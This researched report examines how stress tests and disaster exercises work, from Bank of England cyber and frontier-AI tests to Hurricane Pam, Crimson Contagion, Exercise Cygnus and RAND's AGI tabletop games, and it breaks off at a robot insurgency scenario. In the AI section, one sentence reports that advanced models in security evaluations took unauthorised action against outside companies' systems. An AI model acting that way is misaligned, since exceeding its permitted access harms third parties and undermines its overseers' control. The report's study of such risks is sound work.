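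The Bank published the results in July 2025. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that participants modelled the scenario well and had well-developed plans for their own recovery, but that most had a much weaker grasp of how their decisions could endanger the financial system.

Some firms would have stopped processing transactions altogether, partly because transactions made during the disruption would make the records harder to correct afterwards, and partly because they thought rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers' payments ahead of others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces those rules, replied that firms should consider prioritising the payments that matter most for financial stability, and that sticking rigidly to the order of the queue is more likely to break the rules.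 An authorised attack on a single bank would probably not have revealed this misunderstanding.

Deciding when to disconnect was harder. If a bank learns that hackers have corrupted a settlement system, it can protect itself by cutting the connection. But then it can't send any transactions through that system, and manual workarounds may fail as well. If enough banks disconnect, they can cause the shutdown they fear. Firms also thought they might not be able to get independent assurance that it was safe to reconnect within the time their impact tolerance allowed. The Bank wants firms to find out whether they could keep a reduced connection open, and to have their technology and business staff settle the question together beforehand.

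Another concern was that firms could run short of cash. A firm that expects $50 million from a sale may have promised to pay it to someone else that afternoon. If settlement fails, the firm has to borrow or sell assets quickly. The banks in the test could lend to such customers for a while, but they didn't know enough about their customers' finances to be sure they could meet demand for loans in a long incident.

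These findings are useful, but they rest on what volunteers said they would do. The Bank of England expects all firms to act on them, but it hasn't published a retest. According to its programme page, *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the Bank invites the systemically important firms in rotation. The 2022 and 2024 tests also covered different services. So the 2024 results can't show whether the earlier participants corrected their faults.

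The ECB's 2024 test covered more banks. Finextra, a financial technology news site, reported that the test gave 109 banks a scenario in which all preventive measures failed and an attack badly damaged the databases of their core systems. Most banks only had to answer a questionnaire, but 28 also had to restore systems and prove that they had succeeded. The ECB (2024) found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It used the findings in its yearly review of each bank, so a bank that did badly had to discuss the result with its supervisor.

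A serious attack could hit several countries at once, and their authorities would then have to agree on what to tell markets. In 2019 the French central bank ran a G7 exercise for about two dozen financial authorities, which simulated malicious software infecting a component that many financial firms used. Another G7 exercise, in April 2024, simulated a large attack on financial firms and infrastructure in all seven countries. Both exercises tested how authorities would communicate and coordinate, while other tests cover the defences of individual banks.

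### AI enters the programme

Some of the pressure to add AI came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests, according to Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms. By April 2026 the Bank had agreed to work on such tests. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said that testing would focus on "herding", in which AI systems react alike and make a market sell-off worse, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

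That month Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, thought the company might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", Insurance Journal reported. The Treasury Committee welcomed the Bank's plans but criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the UK's rules for critical suppliers to the financial system before the end of the year.

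In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee treated cyberattacks as the most immediate danger from frontier AI. The Bank confirmed that it was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational test. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, took the report to mean that firms could have less time to deal with weaknesses in their software.

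Other authorities were reaching similar conclusions. At the end of August, Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms. The letter followed security evaluations in which advanced models took unauthorised action against outside companies' systems.

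The plans became more definite in the Bank's November stability report. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 operational stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, and that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. In December, financial authorities are due to practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once.

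The exercises are easy to confuse because the Bank announced some long before their expected dates, and officials have only talked about others.

| Exercise | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud computing provider | Held in October 2026 |
| 2026 operational stress test | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Under way, with findings due in summer 2027 |
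| System-wide exercise on private markets | A deep global recession in which AI companies also lose value | Under way, due to end in 2027 |
| Coordination exercise for authorities | Several frontier AI incidents at once | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| 2027 operational stress test | Disruption caused by frontier AI | Planned |
| Next system-wide exercise | Market turmoil caused by AI | One option under discussion |
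| Capital stress tests of banks | Job losses and loan defaults caused by AI | Under consideration in March 2026 |

The cloud exercises are reasonable preparation for AI incidents, since many banks rent computers from the same few companies and increasingly use their AI services. But neither exercise tests AI itself, and banks' own testing also seems limited. The consultancy KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their bank could withstand a large disruption to its AI systems. About half had tested such a scenario only once, and more than a quarter had never tested one. KPMG has an interest in the result because it advises banks on these matters, but executives' confidence is hard to defend if their bank has never tested such a disruption.

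### Surviving attacks that use AI

The tests have to show whether banks could keep operating if attackers used AI against them. They also have to show whether banks could survive a market crash or recession caused by AI, even one in which every computer kept working. People often confuse these two questions.

Attacks are hard to model partly because attackers' abilities are changing so fast. The Bank's July report cites METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. By early 2026 METR estimated that the length of software task that leading models could complete had been doubling about every four months since 2023. The Bank launched its 2026 operational test in April and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027, about 15 months later. At that rate, task length would grow about thirteenfold between the launch and the findings. A scenario that looks severe when the Bank writes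 it could be fairly ordinary by the time firms read the findings.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent models could complete simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. In one software analysis exercise, a model took under 11 minutes over a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't measure how often such an attack would succeed against a large bank. The Bank also warns that firms shouldn't expect the models' present limits to last.

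AI also weakens an assumption behind threat-led tests, in which testers copy known attackers. The assumption is that only a few groups have the skill to attack a major bank, which was true in the past. *When machines attack*, a paper by Yong (2026) for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires. If so, intelligence about past attackers is less useful for predicting future ones. Yong adds that the same models can help defenders find flaws and respond faster.

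Much depends on whether banks and software companies can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month with AI's help, about 20 times its normal rate. By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and test it before a bank can safely install it.

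The effect on a bank is simple to calculate:

**next month's backlog = this month's backlog + flaws found − flaws fixed**

If a bank has 300 unfixed flaws and each month finds 100 more and fixes 100, its backlog stays at 300. If AI doubles the number it finds to 200 a month and the bank fixes 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 900 after a year, even though the bank is fixing 50% more flaws than before. This count ignores how serious each flaw is, which matters more than the total, but the direction of change is still informative.

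The Bank built three scenarios partly around this backlog. In the most favourable, defenders stay ahead and the backlog is stable, although the constant repairs are a strain. In another, large banks adapt well but a smaller supplier that many of them share does not, so a single failure affects them all. In the worst, models improve quickly, criminals get hold of them, firms adapt too slowly and the backlog rises sharply. The Bank expects firms to have to repair software much more often in all three. Faster repair and recovery are therefore a good investment whichever scenario occurs, which is the kind of conclusion robust decision making is meant to produce.

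Repairing software faster can also cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world. A realistic AI scenario therefore has to include outages that defenders cause by rushing repairs, as well as those that attackers cause.

Testing one bank at a time would also miss much of the problem. In a CBEST test, a bank that needs its software supplier's engineers can probably reach them. If the same flaw hits thirty banks on one morning, the supplier may not be able to help them all. The ESRB (2026), the EU body that monitors risks across the financial system, lists among its main concerns dependence on a few AI, cloud and software providers, and the authorities' own ability to design suitable stress tests. The Bank can bring in the expertise of companies it doesn't regulate by inviting them to join its operational tests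 as observers and advisers, but it has less power to demand repairs from them than from a bank.

### Surviving turmoil that AI causes

A recession or market crash caused by AI is a more familiar problem for a central bank, since it would reach banks through falling asset prices and unpaid loans. But it could come about in opposite ways. If AI disappoints investors, shares in AI companies could fall and some companies that borrowed to build data centres might default. If AI succeeds very quickly, it could put people out of work and ruin businesses whose products it replaces. A bank might withstand one of these and do badly in the other, so a stress test would need to cover both.

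The Bank has taken some account of both. Its current exercise on private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback in AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank also planned to study a shock in which AI destroys jobs and businesses. The Bank would consider adding the results to its capital stress tests to account for a possible surge in defaults by households and companies.

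Loan losses are probably harder to calculate for the case in which AI succeeds rapidly. Bank models estimate these losses from past recessions, in which most people who lost their jobs eventually found similar work. They might not if AI could do that work more cheaply. Rapid success could also affect different borrowers. Well-paid accountants and programmers are relatively safe mortgage borrowers in an ordinary recession, but AI might threaten their incomes first. Banks have no past episode from which to estimate how many of them would default, and the level of unemployment alone wouldn't capture the difference.

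AI companies raise money through shares, bonds, private loans and more complicated arrangements, and the Bank notes in its July report that lenders can struggle to trace their indirect exposure to them. It adds that technology companies and electricity suppliers have become more closely linked. A bank that treats its loans to the two industries as separate risks could see both go bad together. This is the problem of correlated shocks described earlier, but it is harder here because the correlation is new and barely appears in the data.

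Herding is a third possible cause of turmoil, and it can occur whether the technology disappoints or succeeds. Suppose ten AI agents manage funds that hold the same share, and each fund's sale lowers the price by one percentage point. If the agents sell after falls of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, an initial 2% fall triggers one sale, and the price ends 3% down. If all ten sell after a 2% fall, the price ends 12% down. Each agent has followed its instructions, so testing the agents one by one wouldn't reveal the danger. Bank customers' AI agents could cause a similar problem if they all withdrew deposits in response to the same news.

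Regulators have few broadly autonomous AI agents in finance to study. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the financial firms that answered in full, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank of England is therefore running a simulation, Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements. Agents based on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market while researchers watch how they behave together.

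Simulation is a sensible way to study AI trading agents before they become common, but the results will depend on the models and instructions the researchers choose. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions will probably herd more than ten different models. Real firms might also switch off their agents in a crisis, which could calm the market or remove its last buyers. A simulation could still help identify rules that make herding worse, even if it can't predict the size of a crash.

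The two kinds of trouble may arrive together. The Bank points out that geopolitical tension raises the risk of cyberattacks, which could coincide with other stresses. In November the FPC also warned that energy, government debt and AI financing risks could strike together, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). A bank that had passed separate capital and operational tests might still get into difficulty if it faced heavy withdrawals on a day when it could not settle its trades. A regulator would have to put both problems into one scenario to find this out.

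## Exercises of government response and whether they help

Governments also rehearse for disasters that no firm or industry could handle alone, such as a flooded city or a pandemic. Three of the best-known exercises were each followed by a similar real disaster, and the response still went badly. An exercise can fail to help because it never tested the part of the response that later broke down, or because nobody repaired the faults it found. Better scenarios help with untested weaknesses but not with faults that officials already know about.

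| | Hurricane Pam | Crimson Contagion | Exercise Cygnus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | July 2004, Louisiana | January to August 2019, United States | October 2016, United Kingdom |
| Who took part | About 300 emergency officials | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many others | About 950 people from national and local bodies |
| Scenario | A hurricane floods New Orleans | An influenza pandemic, 47 days after the first US case | An influenza pandemic, in its seventh week |
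| Real disaster | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | COVID-19, 2020 | COVID-19, 2020 |

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Louisiana asked for a hurricane exercise in the late 1990s. FEMA agreed because several storms had narrowly missed New Orleans. But according to Van Loo, the agency repeatedly postponed the exercise, by more than five years in total, and dropped several of the proposed scenarios. When the exercise took place, officials from every level of government had to decide how to respond to swamped hospitals, many deaths and hundreds of thousands of people trapped by water.

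The contractor's scenario came close to the physical damage that Katrina caused 13 months later. In the scenario, the storm dropped 20 inches of rain, made 1.1 million people homeless, and flooded or shut down 57 chemical plants. Katrina brought 18 inches, made a million people homeless and affected more than 50 plants. But the scenario had more than 60,000 deaths, while Katrina caused fewer than 2,000, partly because far more people left before the storm than the planners had assumed.

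The exercise left out two problems that became central to the real disaster. FEMA cut the funding after work had begun, so the exercise no longer covered what to do if water broke through the levees. The designers also left out the evacuation before the storm, although they knew that officials were not ready to coordinate the 600 buses needed or to persuade people to leave.

Other problems that came up in the exercise were still unsolved when Katrina struck. All the participants knew that stranded people would need rescue, food and water, but FEMA still had no detailed hurricane plan and had to write procedures during the emergency. It was slow to send rescuers and supplies, and it turned away lorryloads of water donated by Walmart. Firefighters spent days waiting in hotels. Louisiana's governor complained that the state had wanted helicopters and food, while FEMA "wanted to negotiate an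 organizational chart".

Some of this was due to a lack of time, since the final report came too late for large changes and nobody could have rebuilt the levees in 13 months. The participants' rank also mattered. Local officials later testified that they had used lessons from the exercise during Katrina, because they could change how their own offices worked. FEMA's participants could not, since the agency's director had not taken part. The governor had not taken part either.

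### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent most of 2019 rehearsing for an influenza pandemic. It held two tabletop exercises and a seminar, followed by a four-day functional exercise in August that activated more than 35 operations centres. In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home, and US doctors first detect it in Chicago.

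Accounts of the exercise differ on its size. Van Loo writes in one place that the imagined pandemic killed 110 million people worldwide, and in another that it infected 110 million Americans. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) confirms the second version, with a forecast of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States alone. Recorded American deaths from COVID-19 passed 586,000 in May 2021. Van Loo also counts 12 federal agencies in the exercise, while the HHS report lists 19 departments and agencies. Van Loo found no evidence that a final report existed. HHS had dated it January 2020 but released it only that September, after a freedom of information request.

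The exercise's worst omission was testing for the virus. The final report lists diagnostics among the supplies that would be scarce, but none of its main findings concerns how fast laboratories could develop a test or get permission to use one. In 2020 that process was so slow that the United States had little idea how far the virus had spread. South Korea could test 10,000 people a day by late February, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had carried out only about 8,500 tests in total by mid-March, according to figures that Van Loo cites.

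The exercise's starting point helps explain the omission. It began 47 days after the first American case, when the virus was already spreading through the country and the government had declared an emergency. The same day in the real pandemic fell in early March, so the exercise skipped the weeks in which the United States lost track of the virus.

Van Loo thinks a better design team would have caught this by studying South Korea. Slow testing proved deadly there during a 2015 outbreak of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), and the country then passed a law allowing immediate approval of tests in a health crisis.

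The exercise found many other problems. HHS was supposed to lead the national response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. HHS estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, syringes or needles, and could not count on importing them because other countries would want them too. Officials were unsure whether they could use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make companies produce more.

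The smaller faults are at least as instructive. HHS and FEMA used computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff retyped requests from one into the other. Some states never got an answer to their questions. Others resubmitted supply requests that nobody had acknowledged, which added to the backlog. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators, believing it already owned them, and HHS refused. Chicago estimated that closing its schools would cost about $40 million a week, and states realised that some children had no other source of hot meals.

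Many of these problems returned within months. Hospitals ran short of masks and ventilators. Congress approved its first emergency money, $8.3 billion, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case. The exercise had raised the question of who should lead the response, and the government settled it in March, during the crisis, by putting FEMA in charge of coordination. HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, said the Trump administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

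That criticism is fair for the faults the government could have fixed between August and January. It could have written a standard request form, obtained a legal opinion on the Defense Production Act and decided which department was in charge. The criticism is harsh where masks are concerned, because no government could have built a mask industry in that time.

### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

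Britain had more time to act on Exercise Cygnus, which took place over three days in October 2016, more than three years before COVID-19. Ministers took part. Its conclusion was that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. A government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists four main areas of learning and 22 detailed lessons, which officials matched against the work of a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and other programmes.

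After Exercise Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation and later used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. But the government moved many of its planners to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and by June 2020 it had completed only eight of the 22 lessons. The exercise had shown, for example, that social care would struggle if hospitals discharged large numbers of patients to make room. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged patients into care homes, and many of those patients had not been tested for COVID-19.

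Like Crimson Contagion, Cygnus began too late in its scenario. It opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when officials can treat the sick and manage the dead but have little chance of stopping the spread. Participants therefore had no reason to examine whether Britain could trace contacts, test on a large scale or quarantine travellers.

Some officials had discussed those questions earlier in 2016, in a much smaller exercise called Alice. It covered quarantine and contact tracing in an imagined outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Its lessons had little influence on national planning, which remained centred on influenza, so Britain's trouble was partly a failure to combine the lessons of the two exercises.

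### The inquiry and Exercise Pegasus

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy dated from 2011. It focused on coping with influenza and included little on preventing the spread of a different disease. The inquiry also blamed a confusing collection of responsible bodies, advisers who thought too much alike, and a failure to act on the findings of past exercises.

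The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said the government should publish the findings of any national emergency exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. It also recommended that outsiders challenge official plans and that an independent body assess the country's readiness. In its reply, the UK Government accepted that the country had not been as well prepared as it should have been.

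Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first national pandemic exercise on this scale since Cygnus, nine years earlier. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners, according to a parliamentary debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament (2025). The main sessions, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm once it had spread. A fourth phase, on recovery, was to follow in 2026. This design addresses the fault in Cygnus, because participants had to act while containment was still possible. Some bodies also used the exercise to try out new plans. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) progress report describes a pandemic plan for social care that officials were writing to test in Pegasus.

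Pegasus still used only one disease. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) statement says the lessons will apply to others. This is true of command and communication but less true of protective equipment, for example, because a disease that spreads by touch calls for different precautions from one that spreads through the air.

Early findings from Pegasus fed into the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* of 2026, which replaces the 2011 document. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment behind it at about £1 billion. National Health Executive reports that the measures include larger services for mass testing and contact tracing, and bigger stocks of the chemicals that laboratories need for early tests. It is hard to say how much of this came from Pegasus, because the government had already learned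 the same lesson from COVID-19.

The strategy aims to build these capabilities by 2030. The UK Government says the strategy is not a pandemic response plan and does not set out who would do what. Confusion over roles hampered FEMA in 2005 and HHS in 2019, so the operational plans still to come may matter more than the strategy.

Publication has been slower than the inquiry wanted. In January 2026 a minister promised the full report for "this winter", after the recovery phase planned for the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government does not appear to have published it by early December, 13 months after the last of the autumn sessions. Ministers can say the exercise wasn't over until the recovery phase, but the longer officials wait, the more participants will have changed jobs and the harder it is for outsiders to check whether the early faults still exist.

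### Van Loo's diagnosis

Van Loo traces the American failures to four features of the exercises. First, they are voluntary. HHS requires hospital groups to take part in a yearly evacuation test, but no law requires HHS or FEMA to test themselves. Second, they are confidential, so the public learned of Crimson Contagion's draft findings only through a leak during the pandemic. Third, their scenarios are too unimaginative, as with the missing levee breach and laboratory tests. Fourth, they rarely evaluate the agency, so participants come away with experience and a list of issues but no assessment of how well they did.

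Van Loo's diagnosis fits Hurricane Pam best. It fits Cygnus less well, because that exercise's findings were blunt about the country's preparations and the government still did not finish acting on most of them. Crimson Contagion's final report, which Van Loo had not seen, is also fairly frank about national weaknesses, though not about HHS's own performance. It puts first the lack of legal powers, money and factories. These gaps were real, but they are also what an agency would like Congress to hear about. Van Loo notes in passing that a self-serving exercise can always blame a lack of resources.

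In both pandemic cases, no one had a duty to finish fixing the problems, and this seems to have mattered more than a lack of candour.

### Four remedies

Van Loo first proposes that Congress require exercises on a fixed timetable, at least every two or three years for public health, and require the heads of the agencies to take part. This would have prevented FEMA's five-year delay and ensured that people who could order changes took part. Separate agencies within a department may need their own tests, because not every senior team can learn what it has to do from an exercise for the whole of HHS. However, a mandate works only for what it specifies. For example, the law requires airports to hold exercises but not to correct the problems they find.

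Outside oversight would provide some of the missing pressure. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could review an exercise's design, grade the results and report on progress. Van Loo suggests that an academic advisory board would probably have asked about virus testing in 2019, since epidemiologists knew how important it was. Outsiders would also have helped in Louisiana, because state officials were in no position to argue with the agency paying for their exercise.

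For more imaginative scenarios, agencies could appoint senior strategists to look for unfamiliar dangers and for complications within familiar ones, such as a new virus variant that makes a vaccine less effective. However, imagining a disaster has not reliably improved the response to it. In 2014, HHS and other health agencies hired futurists to describe public health in 2030. In one of their scenarios, agencies badly mishandled an influenza pandemic in 2020, and participants at a national workshop gave that scenario a 50% chance. It closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic, but it made little difference to the response.

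In Crimson Contagion, the scale of the harm was fixed in advance, so participants' decisions could not change it. Van Loo proposes the most original remedy, which is to make the harm a result of the exercise and estimate the lives and money that better preparation would have saved. Suppose infections double every five days, and an agency takes six weeks to approve a test when it could have taken two. If nothing else slows the spread, there will be about 49 times as many infections when testing starts as there would have been with the faster approval, a figure that a director would find harder to ignore than a note about "approval processes".

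The number also depends on how fast infections are assumed to double. If they double every seven days, the same delay multiplies them by 16. Van Loo accepts that such estimates are uncertain and recommends publishing ranges with their assumptions. That seems right, but agencies would be tempted to dispute the model when a finding embarrassed them, as banks do with the Federal Reserve's models.

### Would publicity make the tests easier?

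Van Loo wants agencies to publish their exercise results unless they have a good reason not to. One objection is that agencies will choose exercises they can pass if they expect their failures to be made public. Van Loo's own evidence partly supports this. Hundreds of outsiders took part in the American exercises, so FEMA and HHS knew that a harsh report might leak, which may be why they chose not to grade themselves. Publicity could also alarm people needlessly or push leaders to spend too much on the danger featured in the last exercise.

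Keeping results private did not make the tests more demanding either. FEMA kept Hurricane Pam's results private, and the exercise still left out the levees. Secrecy may help officials admit faults, but it also makes those faults easier to forget. The report on Cygnus was candid, but the public did not see it until 2020, so nobody outside government could ask about the lessons that officials had not finished acting on.

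Publicity does less damage if an outside body chooses the scenario. Regulators could also copy the American rule for nuclear plants, under which inspectors mainly penalise an operator for failing to notice its own mistakes. An agency would then lose more by hiding a fault than by reporting it. Details that would help an attacker can stay secret, as they do in the British tests of banks, while the promised repairs and their deadlines are published. These measures don't remove the temptation completely, since agencies will still lobby whoever writes the scenario.

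### War games for financial regulators

Financial crises are usually many years apart, so the officials in charge of one may never have handled another. In *Wargaming Financial Crises* (2015), the law professor John Crawford proposes training exercises in which bank regulators could gain some of that experience beforehand. Armed forces have long used such exercises because they need to practise before a war begins.

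In the proposed war game, regulators must decide which bank to rescue, whom to telephone and what to tell the public, with poor information and little time. Other players can respond in ways the regulators did not expect. A bank stress test, by contrast, calculates losses without requiring regulators to respond. An official who has announced a rescue too late in a game may recognise when to act in a real crisis.

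Van Loo builds on Crawford but wants exercises to test the whole agency as well as train its staff. An exercise could show whether the Federal Reserve has a usable plan for a sudden wave of withdrawals. It could also produce draft laws. Congress wrote its $2.2 trillion relief package of March 2020 within days, surrounded by lobbyists, and might have written a better one from a draft prepared in calmer times, so Van Loo suggests inviting congressional staff to some exercises.

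The weakness of these exercises is that the experience may not carry over to a real crisis. A flight simulator can closely reproduce a real aircraft because engineers understand how the aircraft behaves. Nobody can reproduce a panic among investors as accurately, so a regulator who has learned to succeed in an exercise may have learned something false about markets. Varying the scenarios and having experienced traders play the banks would reduce this risk.

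### What the studies can show

The best evidence is about individuals learning a specific task. Besides the flight simulator experiments mentioned earlier, Van Loo cites a study in which simulator training improved pilots' performance in critical situations. The study of student nurses is weaker because it tested the same students before and after, and some may have improved just from taking the test twice. A much larger review, published in 2011 by David Cook and colleagues, combined 609 studies of simulation in medical training. Compared with no training, simulation greatly improved knowledge and skills and had a smaller but still useful effect on patients. This comparison can't show whether simulation works better than an ordinary lesson of the same length.

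Researchers studying exercises that involve whole hospitals or health services mostly have to rely on what participants say. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that health emergency exercises tended to improve people's knowledge and confidence and to reveal gaps in plans. The group later surveyed health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017 and found that those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. However, keen and well-organised staff may be more likely to attend exercises in the first place.

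Participants' confidence can also be misplaced. Van Loo cites war-game experiments in which players overestimated their chances of winning. An official may therefore feel ready after an exercise even if the agency is not.

Evidence on whole organisations is thinner still, because detecting a benefit would require more comparable disasters than any country has on record. Suppose exercises reduce deaths in a disaster by 20%, which would be a great success, and that luck, weather and geography commonly cause deaths in otherwise similar disasters to differ from the typical number by a factor of nearly three in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a study would need about 315 disasters that followed an exercise and 315 that did not.

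The famous cases can't fill the gap, because people remember them for what happened next. An exercise that led a city to fix its sirens before a storm that killed no one is unlikely to be written about. Van Loo acknowledges both the possibility that such successes go unnoticed and the danger of hindsight.

A less well-known exercise in South Korea probably helped. Reuters later reported that in December 2019 about two dozen of the country's infectious disease experts worked through a scenario in which a family returns from China with an unexplained pneumonia. They developed a way to identify an unknown coronavirus, and used it when the real one arrived weeks later. The exercise was much smaller than Crimson Contagion, but the participants were the people who would do the testing, and they used what they had developed from the first patients onward. However, the reforms after MERS probably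 deserve much of the credit.

An agency can evaluate its exercises before a disaster by counting how many corrections it has finished, and by repeating a task to see whether people do it faster or with fewer mistakes. Britain's count of eight completed lessons out of 22 was a measure of this kind. The count would have been just as informative if COVID-19 had never happened. Publishing it in 2018 would have made it much more useful.

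### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

Governments also use scores to judge readiness. The best known is the Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 based on factors such as laboratories, health care and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.0. When COVID-19 arrived, the two top-ranked countries had some of the highest death tolls among rich countries, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of two years.

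One reason is that an index mostly records what a country has. A country earns points for a laboratory even if the government does not let it run tests in an emergency, and for a plan even if ministers ignore it. It earns none for being a remote island, as New Zealand is. The index also did not adequately capture whether people would follow official advice.

Poor data on deaths made preparedness scores look like worse predictors of COVID-19 deaths than they were. If a well-prepared country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 95 of them, while a badly prepared one has 200 and records 40, the badly prepared country appears to have less than half the death rate. Rich countries tend to score highly, record deaths more fully and have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease, so preparation can look useless or even harmful.

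Researchers disagree about how much of the link between preparedness scores and outcomes remains after correcting for such differences. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a large international group, adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a better predictor. If the link between trust and infections was causal, the group estimated, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have reduced infections by about 40%.

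Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They counted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include many that countries failed to record as COVID-19. After they adjusted for age, countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States remained a striking exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but excess deaths are a better measure for this purpose than recorded COVID-19 deaths.

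The two results use different outcome measures, and both rely on estimates for countries with poor records, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scores may well help distinguish a country with working hospitals from one without them, but they are a poor guide to how two rich countries will compare, since both have laboratories and differ in how they use them.

An exercise can at least partly examine that use. When the index ranked the United States and Britain highest, each government had already run an exercise that showed it was not ready. The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, had ended two months earlier.

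## Tabletop exercises on AI crises

Since 2024, governments, research institutes and AI companies have been rehearsing for emergencies caused by artificial intelligence. Most of the exercises they have described publicly are tabletop exercises. For most AI emergencies outside finance, there is little or no plan to test, so organisers use the exercises largely to find out what a plan would need. Officials rehearsing for influenza, by contrast, usually have a plan to try out, and financial regulators are adding AI to existing tests.

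### The Day After method

RAND has probably run more of these exercises than anyone else. It uses a format called "The Day After", which it had earlier applied to nuclear proliferation and, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, to attacks on information systems. The current series concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe how an exercise works:

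1. The organisers invite ten to 16 people and give them roles. In the American version, the players usually form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players defend the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present one, and answers their questions.
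3. The players work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president.
4. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. They then look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.
5. Notetakers record what the players argued about and what they wished they had.
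6. RAND repeats the scenario with other groups. Analysts compare the notes and sort the results into issues the players had to judge, capabilities they wanted, and playbooks, meaning plans that say who does what in a given kind of emergency.

The exercise takes two hours and the players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat it easily. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025 and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

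Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop in response to crises, and want officials to think about those crises beforehand. Governments often do behave this way, but the view is less useful as a guide to how they should behave, since a rule that prevented a crisis would be worth more than a well-practised response to it.

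### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

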